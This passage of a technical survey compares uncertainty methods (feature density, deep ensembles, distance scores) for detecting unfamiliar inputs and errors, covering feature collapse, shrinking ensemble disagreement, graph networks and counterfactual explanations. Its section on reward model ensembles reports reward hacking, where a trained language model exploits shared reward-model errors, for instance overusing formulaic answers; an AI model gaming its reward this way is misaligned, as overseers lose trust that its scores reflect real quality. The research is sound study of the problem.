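For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the density and the ensemble were nearly tied. With 100 classes and house numbers, disagreement among five networks was about ten points worse than the density and no better than the entropy of a single network.

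The ImageNet result needs some caution. ImageNet-O consists of images chosen because an ordinary ResNet-50 assigned them to a wrong class with high confidence, and the table's last row is for networks of that design. This explains why entropy was close to chance. It probably also put the ensemble at a disadvantage to feature density, since the ensemble's members are likely to be confident about many of the same images, and nobody selected the images for high feature density.

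### Feature collapse

The density score can fail badly if the features are unsuitable. Training rewards a classifier only for keeping information that separates the classes. If a blue background is enough to tell airplanes from trucks, the network may discard most of the rest of the picture and give a photograph of the open sea the features of a typical airplane. The photograph then has a high feature density, although the training set contains nothing like it. This failure is called feature collapse, and no density model fitted to the features afterwards can recover the lost information.

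To prevent it, Mukhoti and colleagues require distances in feature space, $d_F$, to stay within fixed multiples of distances between inputs, $d_I$:

$$K_L\,d_I(x_1,x_2) \;\le\; d_F\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big) \;\le\; K_U\,d_I(x_1,x_2)$$

The lower limit keeps the features of different images apart, and the upper limit stops tiny changes in an image from moving its features far. Constrained layers of the same kind that SNGP uses encourage both.

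The experiments suggest that how well feature density works depends heavily on the network's design. On ImageNet-O, the feature density of VGG-16, which has no residual connections, reached an AUROC of only 0.543, compared with 0.606 for the disagreement of a VGG-16 ensemble. In a second test, networks trained on digits were shown pictures of clothing. The densities of the digits and the clothing overlapped for VGG-16 and for the small network LeNet, but not for a ResNet with the distance constraint.

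So the density in the previous table is the density of the features the network kept, not directly p(x). An ensemble may be less affected by this loss of information, because its members can discard different information and then disagree about the image, which would fit the VGG-16 result. But if all the members discard the same information, the ensemble will also fail to flag the image as far from the training data.

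Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested a training penalty that pulls each image's features toward the centre of its class. The penalty raised accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4% but lowered the average AUROC of a distance-based detector from 0.948 to 0.937. Feature collapse would be expected to have this effect, but the evidence is weak because each figure comes from one training run and repeated runs with the penalty varied by almost as much.

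### Ambiguous but familiar images

Entropy is also high for familiar images that are hard to classify, a different weakness that Gal and Smith had already tried to avoid. To show this, Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, a dataset that combines the usual handwritten digits with many artificial ones that could be read in more than one way. The entropy of a single network was high for the ambiguous digits, as it should be, but for pictures of clothing it could be anywhere from low to high, depending on the network.

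They also prove that if an ensemble's disagreement can distinguish strange images from ambiguous ones, a single network's entropy must be unreliable. The ensemble's predictive entropy is its disagreement plus the average entropy of its members. Suppose a strange image and an ambiguous digit have the same predictive entropy, but the members disagree more about the strange image. Their average entropy must then be lower for the strange image, so at least one member is more certain about it than about the digit. A developer who had trained only that member and relied on its entropy would have trusted its prediction for the strange image more than its prediction for the digit.

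For example, predictive entropy was the same for the coin and the Swahili word from the first section, but each ensemble member was far more certain about the word.

The problem is mostly not visible in standard benchmarks because their creators removed ambiguous images. When few familiar images are ambiguous, high predictive entropy nearly always means that the image is unfamiliar. This is why predictive entropy and disagreement are so close in the CIFAR rows above, and it may be why many papers report only predictive entropy.

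The problem becomes visible when a score has to choose training data. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits, repeatedly added the five digits with the highest uncertainty, and retrained. With a pool of ordinary digits, the network needed this many labels to reach 90% accuracy:

| Score used to choose digits | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Disagreement of three networks | 155 |
| Feature density | 160 |
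| Predictive entropy of three networks | 185 |
| Entropy of one network | 245 |

The next experiment used a pool with 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Choosing which digits to label by feature density led to 70% accuracy after 240 labels, while choosing by the entropy of one network never got past about 50%, presumably because it kept selecting ambiguous digits. Disagreement among the ensemble's members also did far better than single-network entropy, and the ensemble's predictive entropy did worse than feature density.

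So disagreement and density were similarly useful for this task. This doesn't show that they ranked the digits in the same order, because any score that selects new digits rather than ambiguous ones would do well here.

### Reservations about single-network methods

In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) doubt that a tie on benchmarks favours a density over an ensemble, even though the density needs one network and the ensemble needs five. They point out that a separate program could detect unfamiliar inputs perfectly by looking only at the images, without indicating which of the classifier's predictions are wrong. They argue that a good measure of epistemic uncertainty should also rise as the model's performance falls.

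Postels and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty from several single-network methods tracks performance as conditions change. The methods included SNGP and the density score of Mukhoti and colleagues, with dropout and ensembles as baselines. The tests used gradual changes to photographs and street scenes, some made with artificial corruptions and others with a driving simulator. The single-network methods detected unfamiliar data well, but their uncertainty was a poor guide to performance under these changes, and Postels and colleagues conclude that this undermines the methods' practical value.

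Mukhoti and colleagues had found the opposite when a network had to label every pixel of a photograph. Feature density beat an ensemble of three networks on all three measures of how well uncertainty matched errors, and it took 264 milliseconds per image compared with the ensemble's 876. But their test images came from the same dataset as the training images. The two findings are compatible if feature density predicts errors well under familiar conditions and less well when conditions change.

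Postels and colleagues also found that, for some ways of constraining the features, the strength of the constraint had little relation to how well the method worked. This casts some doubt on the explanation that these methods succeed because they preserve distances. One difficulty is that the constraint uses a fixed distance between inputs, usually the straight-line distance between pixel values. Shifting a striped shirt sideways by one stripe's width can change almost every pixel without changing what the picture shows.

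Modelling the inputs themselves does not solve the problem either. Postels and colleagues discuss invertible networks, which estimate the density of whole images and cannot discard information before the final classification step. These networks can still fail on out-of-distribution images. A comparison between an ensemble and "the density" therefore depends on which density model is used and how well it works far from its own training data.

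### Intensive-care records

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, trained models on medical records to predict whether adults in intensive care would die. The records covered 40,406 admissions to a US hospital, with 44 measurements for each. The unfamiliar inputs were 5,357 admissions of newborns. They replaced each newborn's age with the adult average so that no detector could identify the newborns by age alone.

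| Model | Plain confidence, AUROC | Disagreement, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Five-member ensemble | 0.701 | 0.752 |
| Bayesian network, variational inference | 0.688 | 0.802 |

For both models, disagreement separated newborns from adults better than plain confidence did, which is evidence for the detection claim outside image classification. But the ensemble still ranked the adult as more unusual than the newborn in about one in four pairs. The approximate Bayesian network did better than the ensemble, which reverses their usual ranking. Toure and Stephens trained only one ensemble, so we can't tell how much its result would vary.

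The ensemble's average disagreement was 2.3 times as high for newborns as for adults, but its AUROC was only 0.752. A few very high values can raise an average with little effect on how often a newborn scores higher than an adult, which is what AUROC measures. Toure and Stephens also tried the variance of the predicted probabilities, summed over the two classes. Its average was 2.7 times as high for newborns, but its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.750. A severalfold rise in average uncertainty on unfamiliar data is therefore weak evidence that the uncertainty can identify individual unfamiliar cases.

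They warn that their comparison doesn't show that any of these scores is a reliable detector in general, citing the overconfidence of ReLU classifiers as one reason.

### Recent comparisons on CIFAR-10

Yoon and Kim compared a five-member ensemble with MoDEX, their own method, in which a single network predicts a distribution over class probabilities instead of one set of them. All the scores below are percentages, and the last three rows are AUPR, not AUROC:

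| Test | Random score | Five-member ensemble | MoDEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10 | 92.55 | 92.46 |
| Detecting errors | about 92.5 | 99.32 | 99.18 |
| Detecting SVHN | about 28 | 84.77 | 91.58 |
| Detecting CIFAR-100 | 50 | 89.15 | 89.28 |

The value for a random score differs by row because it equals the share of inputs that count as positive. In the detection tests, the positives are the familiar images, and SVHN's 26,032 test images outnumber the 10,000 from CIFAR-10. So the ensemble's 84.77 can't be compared with the AUROC of 0.972 that Mukhoti and colleagues report for the same two datasets, and it doesn't mean that SVHN was harder to detect than CIFAR-100.

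In the table, the ensemble was clearly behind on house numbers, level on CIFAR-100 and very slightly ahead at detecting its own errors. It also took about two and a half times as long as MoDEX to process a batch of images.

Ray's study includes two popular distance scores. Both use the features of one trained network. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to one of the closest training images (the k-th closest, for some chosen k). The Mahalanobis score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre, much as in CALM. The study measured an ensemble's disagreement by the variance of its probabilities. These are the AUROC values:

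| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100, 50 unrelated classes | Random noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, confidence | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 | 0.867 |
| Five-member ensemble, variance | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.883 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 | 0.897 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.856 | 0.679 |

The nearest-neighbour score has the highest average in this table, but only because of the noise images. The ensemble did better on both sets of real photographs. The comparison also favours the ensemble, which had 95.3% accuracy, while the distance scores used a network with 87.1% accuracy. A fair comparison would have computed the distance scores using one of the ensemble's members.

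The noise column is the most informative for the distance claim. A photograph of a mushroom is surely more like a photograph of a horse than random noise is, and the nearest-neighbour score detected noise almost perfectly. The ensemble detected noise hardly better than it detected unfamiliar photographs, and less well than a single network's confidence did. If its disagreement had risen steadily with distance, the ensemble should have detected noise easily. This is a small study with one ensemble, but the result agrees with the two-dimensional maps, on which ensembles were confident in places far from any data.

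The Mahalanobis score did far worse here than the closely related feature density score did in Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) explains that the Mahalanobis score assumes that each class's features form a roughly Gaussian cloud of similar shape, which may not be true in a deep network. Mukhoti and colleagues let each class have its own shape, which worked better on all their datasets except SVHN. Distance scores depend on both the features and the assumed shape of the data, so one poor result doesn't discredit them in general.

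The choice of network can matter more than the choice of method. For telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN, the studies report ensemble AUROCs of 0.972, 0.924 and 0.877. The single network of Mukhoti and colleagues reached 0.944 using only the entropy of its predictions, higher than two of the three ensembles. The ensemble AUROC of 0.972 is therefore specific to one network design and training method.

### Finding unfamiliar inputs and finding errors

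Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task from detecting mistakes, although people often expect one uncertainty score to do both. The two tasks look alike when the unfamiliar images belong to new classes, because a network trained to classify only animals and vehicles is wrong about every house number. They differ for corrupted images, which can be unfamiliar and still be classified correctly. In the first table of this section, the ensemble correctly classified 57.5% of the most heavily corrupted images.

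A perfect error detector would give a score of 1 to every wrong prediction and 0 to every correct one. If it were used to tell those corrupted images from clean ones, with ties counted as half, its AUROC would be only about 0.69, because the network classifies most of the corrupted images correctly and they would score 0. A perfect novelty detector would flag all the corrupted images, but it would not show which 42.5% of them the network got wrong.

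Some recent evaluations test error detection and novelty detection separately. *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on medical imaging, tests error detection by setting aside the most uncertain cases and measuring the error rate among the rest, and it tests novelty detection with altered radiographs. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a software library, includes separate results for both tasks on driving scenes, where ensembles of four networks did best on most metrics.

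Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, studied the conflict between the tasks in a simulation. Their motivation is the detection of fake videos, where people can check only a small share of a classifier's decisions and want that share to contain as many errors as possible. They tested no trained network. Each member m of a simulated ensemble gives a case the score

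$$a_m = y\mu + u + \varepsilon_m$$

where y is the true label, +1 or −1, and μ is the strength of the evidence for it. The term u is an error that all members share, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the member's own noise. In most settings, 40% of the cases were "shifted", meaning that the members' own noise was two to six times as large as usual. The shifted cases play the part of unfamiliar inputs.

They queued the 10% of cases with the highest uncertainty for review and counted how many of the ensemble's errors were in the queue. In all 40 settings of the main experiment, ranking cases by disagreement caught fewer errors than ranking them by predictive entropy, with a gap of 13 to 65 percentage points.

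The reason is that averaging removes most of the members' own noise but none of the error they share. Take the main settings, with μ = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for u, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.3 in ordinary cases and 1.8 in shifted ones. If the ensemble classifies by its average score, the error rates are:

| Members | Errors in ordinary cases | Errors in shifted cases |
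|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9% | 19% |
| 50 | 2.3% | 3.7% |

Disagreement identifies the shifted cases far more reliably with 50 members than with three. But the larger ensemble is also nearly as accurate on those cases as on ordinary ones, so sending them to a reviewer mostly wastes time. In the simulations with this noise level, the shortfall of disagreement grew from 13 points with three members to 57 with 50. Bernardino and Aparicio also prove that, for classification by the average score, the extra information that the members' scatter provides about errors shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of members.

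The size of the effect depends on the simulation's assumption that shifted cases increase only the members' own noise and never the error they share. This assumption is probably too favorable to ensembles. In an earlier section, strong gravity led all the pendulum networks to make nearly the same large mistake. If unfamiliar inputs also increase the shared error, a score that detects those inputs will catch more mistakes than it did in this simulation.

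Toure and Stephens provide some evidence from trained networks. Their models graded 7,948 retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. They set aside the 20% of photographs with the highest uncertainty, then counted how many of the remaining patients who needed treatment were wrongly graded as safe.

| Model | Score | Patients wrongly graded as safe | Accuracy on remaining photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
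| Variational inference | Predictive entropy | 40.1% | 84.2% |
| Variational inference | Disagreement | 33.9% | 83.8% |
| MC dropout | Predictive entropy | 29.4% | 87.1% |
| MC dropout | Disagreement | 45.9% | 86.4% |

Across all errors, predictive entropy was slightly better than disagreement with both models. The difference was in the same direction as in the simulation but much smaller. For the dangerous errors, disagreement missed fewer patients than predictive entropy when the model used variational inference, but many more when it used MC dropout.

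## Large and pretrained models, whose members disagree less

In several experiments, ensembles of larger networks disagreed less than ensembles of smaller ones. One would expect the opposite, because ensemble members can only disagree about what their training does not determine, and a larger network has more ways to fit the same examples.

### Disagreement across model and data sizes

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten networks, each with two hidden layers, on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs. They varied layer width and the number of training examples. For each combination, they averaged the mutual information over ordinary test images and divided it by ln 10, its maximum for ten classes. They then repeated the experiment with MC dropout. The "hole" in the title is a region in the grid of layer widths and training set sizes,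 unlike the uncertainty holes discussed earlier, which are regions of input space.

On MNIST, disagreement fell with more training data, as expected, but it also fell with wider networks. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks with few training examples, where it was expected to peak. The larger networks were at least as accurate as the smaller ones, so poor accuracy doesn't explain the result. An ensemble of ten ResNet-18 image networks also gave unexpected results. Below about 1,000 training images, disagreement rose with more images, and it hardly differed between correct and incorrect predictions.

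In a follow-up, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, counted how often disagreement changed in the expected direction from one step of the grid to the next. The hidden layers ranged from 128 and 64 units to 2,048 and 1,024, and the training sets from 0.5% of the available data to all of it. These are the results for standard ensembles:

| Training data | Disagreement fell with more data | Disagreement rose with a larger network |
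|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% of steps | 0% |
| SVHN | 88% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 42% | 15% |

The theory behind these expectations is weaker than it may seem. Fellaji and colleagues prove that more data reduce mutual information on average under the exact posterior, and conclude that the ensembles must approximate the posterior poorly. But their proof averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. When real labels are ones the model gave low probability, even an exact posterior can become more uncertain.

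For the effect of size, they use Bayesian linear regression with m uncorrelated features, where the variance is

$$\frac{m}{1/\sigma_0^2 + N/\sigma^2}$$

Here $\sigma_0^2$ is the prior variance of each weight, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $N$ is the number of examples. With both variances at 1 and 99 examples, the result is 0.1 for 10 features and 1 for 100. This calculation assumes that each added weight keeps the full prior variance, so the functions become more variable as the model grows. Designers usually give wider networks smaller starting weights to prevent this. If each weight has a prior variance of $1/m$ instead, the result is 0.09 for 10 features and 0.5 for 100, and never exceeds 1. A steady fall is still surprising, but no theorem rules it out for neural networks.

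The training schedule may explain part of the hole at small data sizes. Fellaji and Pennerath trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, so networks trained on few examples presumably received far fewer weight updates. Networks whose weights have barely changed since initialization tend to give all classes similar probabilities, which keeps mutual information low. The schedule wouldn't explain why width mattered on the full training set.

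### Effects on detection

Fellaji and Pennerath also tested how well disagreement detects unfamiliar images, using pictures of clothing for MNIST and house numbers for CIFAR-10. For MNIST, average disagreement was higher on the unfamiliar images everywhere on the grid, though the gap was smaller for larger ensemble members. For CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell below 0.5, which is worse than chance, in two regions: large networks with few examples and small networks with many. They had no explanation for the second. Large networks with many examples detected the house numbers well.

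A shrinking gap isn't necessarily a problem, as some results by Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, show. He trained ensembles of ten digit classifiers whose two hidden layers had 64 and 32 units, multiplied by a width factor:

| Width factor | Disagreement on digits | Disagreement on clothing | Clothing relative to digits | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 5.7 | 0.824 |
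| 4 | 0.023 | 0.192 | 8.2 | 0.840 |
| 32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 10.0 | 0.847 |
| 128 | 0.0096 | 0.110 | 11.5 | 0.848 |

The gap in disagreement between clothing and digits fell by almost half, from 0.188 to 0.100. But disagreement fell faster on the digits than on the clothing, so the ratio doubled and detection improved slightly. The detection claim therefore held here despite the collapse in disagreement. However, an alarm threshold set for the narrow networks would miss many of the images it had caught if a developer switched to wide ones.

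### A large network as an ensemble inside itself

Kirsch's explanation starts from an ensemble of ensembles. Suppose that each member is itself the average of k independent sub-models, whose predictions at some input have variance τ². The variance between members is then

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f_j(x)\right) = \frac{\tau^2}{k}$$

With 100 sub-models per member, the members disagree only 1% as much as the sub-models do. The sub-models still disagree, but averaging within each member hides it. Measured by mutual information, the disagreement among all the sub-models equals the disagreement between members plus the average disagreement within them, and only the first part remains visible.

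Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 image networks trained on CIFAR-10. He first treated them as 24 members, then averaged them in groups of two, three and so on, up to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, they disagreed steadily less, and their disagreement became slowly worse at detecting images of house numbers. Detection may have worsened partly because there were fewer groups to compare, since two groups give a much noisier estimate than 24. A one-dimensional regression example avoids this problem by always using ten groups. Uncertainty still fell as the groups grew, including in the gaps between training points. Groups of decision trees behaved the same way.

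He then proposes that a wide network does something similar internally. Each unit receives a sum over many units in the previous layer, and this sum may act like an average over many small sub-networks. An ensemble of wide networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles.

### How well the evidence supports this explanation

The theory of Dern and colleagues offers some support for the averaging account. In their random-feature models, an ensemble of M models with D features each performs about as well as a single model with MD features. They found a similar pattern in neural networks trained on house prices, and they cite earlier experiments in which four image networks and one network four times as wide made strongly correlated predictions, even on unfamiliar images. Their variance formula for normally distributed features also fits the account. It contains the factor 1/(D − N −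 1), so once D is much larger than the number of examples N, doubling the features halves the variance.

Kirsch's own table fits less well. If the number of sub-models grew in proportion to width, a 128-fold increase in width should have cut disagreement to under 1% of its original value. Disagreement fell only to about a quarter on digits and a half on clothing, where it did not fall at all between width factors 32 and 128.

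The theory of very wide networks could explain why disagreement levelled off. In an ordinary ensemble, the disagreement that comes from the random starting functions remains at any width, so total disagreement should fall toward a floor above zero. Kirsch cites the theory for the claim that infinitely wide networks reach the same function from any starting weights, but this is true only if the network's output before training is zero, as it is in the set-up of Dern and colleagues.

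Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden sub-models. He extracted ten smaller classifiers from a single wide digit classifier by learning which rows and columns of its weights to keep. Their disagreement nearly matched that of a separately trained ensemble of the same width. However, he trained these selections to differ as much as possible. Finding them doesn't show that the large network had been averaging them, and Kirsch acknowledges that his results don't prove the mechanism.

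He needed no such training for pretrained image networks. These networks usually average their features over all positions in an image before classifying it. Without that step, the network makes a separate prediction at each position, and the disagreement among these predictions can serve as an uncertainty score. For several networks, this score was better by some measures at predicting errors than the entropy of the original prediction, but it was often less well calibrated. Results for MaxViT, a transformer, were mixed.

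Averaging also would not explain why adding data to a network of fixed size increased disagreement, which is the oddest part of the hole. Several causes probably contribute, and averaging is a plausible cause of the effect of width.

### Agreement from a shared bias

Ensemble members can also agree because their design leads them all to learn the same kind of function. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, found this in graph neural networks of ordinary size. These networks work on linked data points, called nodes, such as sensors along connected roads. Each layer mixes a node's features with those of its neighbours, which makes predictions for neighbouring nodes similar.

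When a five-member ensemble estimated traffic speeds across a road network, its uncertainty was low everywhere and sometimes highest at the training nodes, which is close to the opposite of the distance claim. A Gaussian process on the same roads became more uncertain away from the training nodes, as it should. The ensemble's average negative log-probability (lower is better) was 2.39, worse than both the Gaussian process at 0.98 and predicting the same normal distribution everywhere, at 1.37.

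The ensembles did better on other graph datasets but rarely gained much over a single network. For classification, they gave the correct labels less than 1% more probability, whereas the gain in the image studies that Vieira and colleagues cite is about 20%. Averaging the members' weights into one network generally made it worse, which shows that the members had reached different weights, even though they computed nearly the same function. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) notes more generally that many settings of the weights can represent one function, so variation in predictions may not reveal all the uncertainty about the weights.

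Vieira and colleagues prove a limit on disagreement that depends on smoothness. They measure roughness by the sum of squared differences between the predictions at linked nodes. If every member fits the training labels exactly, the total variance over the other nodes is at most

$$\frac{\rho - E_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

Here ρ is the members' average roughness, $E_{\min}$ is the least roughness that can fit the labels, and λ is smaller when some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes. For example, a chain might have a training node at each end, both labelled 0, and members with an average roughness of 0.02. With one node between the training nodes, λ is 2 and the total variance is at most 0.01. With nine nodes between them, λ is about 0.098 and the total variance can reach about 0.2. So the theorem allows more disagreement far from the training nodes but does not guarantee it.

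Smoothing can't be the whole explanation, because a Bayesian network of a similar design scored 1.32 on the traffic task. This theorem also doesn't explain the collapse in ordinary image classifiers, because they don't smooth over a graph. The theorem does show that low disagreement alone isn't evidence of hidden averaging.

Shared bias and averaging can also act together, so that ensemble members become more accurate but their disagreement understates their errors far more. Suppose each sub-model's error is the sum of a part shared by all sub-models and an independent part, each with variance 1. If each ensemble member is one sub-model, the variance between members is 1 and their mean squared error is 2. If each member averages 100 sub-models, the variance between members drops to 0.01, but the mean squared error drops only to 1.01.

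### Reward models built on the same pretrained weights

Pretraining adds another source of shared error. A developer who wants several large models usually starts them all from the same pretrained weights, then briefly trains each one further (fine-tuning) with a different random seed. The members therefore have most of their learned features in common, and they tend to lack the same features that the pretrained network failed to learn.

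Reward models are a well-studied example. A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to predict how highly people would rate a response. Developers then train another language model to produce responses that score well. As that training continues, the responses drift away from those that people rated, and the language model may learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model, which is called reward hacking or overoptimization. If disagreement between the ensemble's members rose reliably on unfamiliar responses, subtracting it from the reward would prevent this.

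Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with five reward models that started from the same pretrained weights. The members differed only in the starting weights of the final scoring layer and in the order of their training data. Two conservative ways of combining the scores take either the lowest one or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Here is how they treat two made-up responses, with a multiple of 0.5:

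| Members' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The conservative scores penalise the first response because one member scores it differently from the others. If the second response is also bad but all the members score it highly, no way of combining their scores can show that it is bad.

The experiments used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. When the language model generated many responses and kept the one with the highest score, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over single reward models. With 25% of the training labels deliberately wrong, the improvement was about 75%. In that case, the two conservative scores prevented overoptimization completely, but the plain mean did not. With reinforcement learning, preventing overoptimization also required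 a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance.

These results show that even members with the same pretraining can disagree usefully. But the gold model also supplied the training labels, so the experiments can't detect mistakes it shares with the ensemble.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human ratings for two of their three tasks and examined the effect of pretraining directly. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five copies of a language model from different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar data, the 25 models in each set were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of about one percentage point or less.

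The reward models disagreed about responses chosen to score highly under one of them. Models with a different pretraining seed from that one gave those responses much lower scores than models with the same seed did, and the difference did not disappear at larger sizes. Two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning as the responses moved away from the original ones, which supports the claim that disagreement increases, on average, with distance from the training data.

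Ensembles with different pretraining seeds therefore worked better than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, and both beat single reward models. But neither eliminated reward hacking. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and those trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. The reward models in each ensemble shared the preferences behind these habits, so their disagreement did not reveal the problem.

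Reward hacking is a harder test than a benchmark with a fixed set of unfamiliar inputs, because training searches for responses with high scores and low disagreement, and these include the members' shared errors. An ensemble could fail this test even if its average disagreement on unfamiliar responses is high.

Limited memory and computation push developers to share more weights among ensemble members. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that ensembles of reward models need extra memory and computation even when each member is only an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a common model. Adapters can make members differ in how they use the pretrained features, but not in the pretraining itself, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that the pretraining seed mattered most.

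### Making members disagree again

One remedy is to train the members toward different answers. Fellaji and colleagues tested the conflictual loss described earlier, adding the equivalent of one artificial example of a member's favoured class for every 20 real examples. Disagreement then changed in the expected direction in at least 96% of the steps on their grid, for both data and model size. Its effect on detection was much smaller. These are averages over the whole grid:

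| Training data | Disagreement, standard | Disagreement, conflictual | AUROC, standard | AUROC, conflictual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.014 | 0.245 | 0.883 | 0.862 |
| SVHN | 0.079 | 0.427 | 0.772 | 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.102 | 0.507 | 0.691 | 0.742 |

On MNIST, disagreement became 17 times as large, but detection got slightly worse. Increasing disagreement helps detection only if it increases more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

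*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis, Spadon and colleagues, 2026) studies the most extreme form of sharing, in which all members use one frozen network and differ only in their final layer. Such members tend to become nearly identical. An existing correction forces their weights to point in different directions. On a small image network, it raised a measure of weight diversity from 0.04 to 0.98, but the AUROC for house numbers fell from 0.697 to 0.685. As with the graph networks, making the weights more different did not make the predictions differ in a useful way.

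Gillis and colleagues instead gave each member a small extra layer and penalised correlations between the members' activations. On the small network, this raised the variance of the predictions on familiar images from 0.05 to 9.3 thousandths, compared with 22.1 for a full deep ensemble. On two larger networks, the AUROC for detecting images from a very different dataset rose from 0.892 to 0.912 and from 0.922 to 0.946. For images more similar to the training data, the method helped on one network and made almost no difference on the other. These gains are modest for such a large increase in variance. The members still share one set of frozen features, so they cannot undo feature collapse.

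*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) creates an ensemble from a single trained network. For each member, the method copies the network, randomly changes the weights of a hidden layer, and refits the next layer by least squares so that its outputs on a set of familiar examples stay close to the original ones. The members therefore agree on familiar inputs, but on other inputs the refitting may not cancel the random changes.

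Quint proves an upper limit on the change that remains after the correction. The limit rises with the input's leverage (the score from linear regression) relative to the familiar examples. Like the graph theorem, this limit allows disagreement far from the data but doesn't guarantee it.

Quint tested networks that predicted how simulated robots would move, and compared their disagreement with distance from the familiar examples, measured in a hidden layer. The rank correlations were 0.90 for one robot and 0.75 for another. They remained at 0.69 to 0.86 among inputs with the same degree of shift, so they did not come only from mixing familiar and unfamiliar inputs. This is good evidence that disagreement tracks distance in feature space, for a method designed to make members agree near the data. But this relationship did not hold for every robot. When random actions replaced skilled ones,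 uncertainty detected the change with an AUROC of at least 0.98 for three robots but only 0.343 for a humanoid, where the unfamiliar inputs mostly received lower uncertainty than the familiar ones.

Quint also tested image classifiers, using predictive entropy as the score. "Near" images resemble the training photographs but show other classes, while "far" images include textures and, for CIFAR-10, house numbers. These are the AUROC values:

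| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-member deep ensemble | 0.911 | 0.946 | not tested | not tested |
| Perturbed copies of one network | 0.916 | 0.951 | 0.765 | 0.879 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.880 | 0.933 | 0.788 | 0.926 |

On CIFAR-10, the perturbed copies slightly outperformed the deep ensemble. Training the network took 8,010 seconds, and creating the copies added at most about 100 seconds, although each copy must still make its own prediction for every new image. On ImageNet, perturbed copies of a pretrained transformer with 86.6 million parameters did better than the network's plain confidence but worse than Mahalanobis distance in its features. For someone who has one large pretrained network and only wants to rank images by unfamiliarity, measuring distance in its features may therefore work better than building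 an ensemble from it.

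## Counterfactual explanations that use ensemble uncertainty in place of a density model

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would change its classification. For example, if a classifier predicts that a landlord's house is unlikely to sell for $300,000, the explanation might be that repainting the kitchen would change the prediction to likely.

Schut and colleagues, who use this example, add that the altered input should be realistic and unambiguous. It doesn't help an owner to hear that the house would sell if the garage were rebuilt into 100 small rooms. An input can also be unrealistic when each feature is normal but the combination is strange, as in a house with one bedroom and six bathrooms.

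Searching only for the smallest change to an input that alters the classifier's prediction may produce an adversarial example instead of a counterfactual explanation. The mathematics of the two searches is almost the same, but a counterfactual explanation also has to make sense to a person, beyond fooling the classifier.

Earlier methods kept counterfactuals realistic with an additional model of the inputs, such as an autoencoder. Schut and colleagues used the classifier's own uncertainty instead, to avoid building and maintaining an additional model.

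### From realism to confidence

Their argument has five steps:

1. A counterfactual x′ for the target class y′ is realistic if p(x′ | y′), its density among the training inputs of that class, is high.
2. By Bayes' rule, p(x′ | y′) is proportional to p(y′ | x′) p(x′). The classifier already estimates p(y′ | x′).
3. Epistemic uncertainty is low where p(x′) is high, so low uncertainty can replace high density.
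4. Predictive entropy includes both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. An input with low predictive entropy is therefore both realistic and unambiguous.
5. The cross-entropy loss, −ln p̄(y′ | x′), and the predictive entropy reach their minimum together, so the search needs only the loss.

Without a density model, the method searches only for an input that the ensemble assigns to the target class with high confidence. An attacker could use the same objective to find a high-confidence adversarial example, so the method works only if the ensemble is uncertain about unrealistic inputs.

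### Weak points in the argument

Defining realism by density is reasonable, although density depends on the scale used for each feature. Bayes' rule correctly makes p(x′ | y′) proportional to p(y′ | x′)p(x′). However, once p(y′ | x′) exceeds 0.5, increasing it further can at most double p(x′ | y′), while p(x′) can vary by many orders of magnitude. Suppose one candidate has a class probability of 0.99 and a density of 1, and another has 0.90 and 5. The products are 0.99 and 4.5, so the second is much more realistic, but the first scores higher under the final objective.

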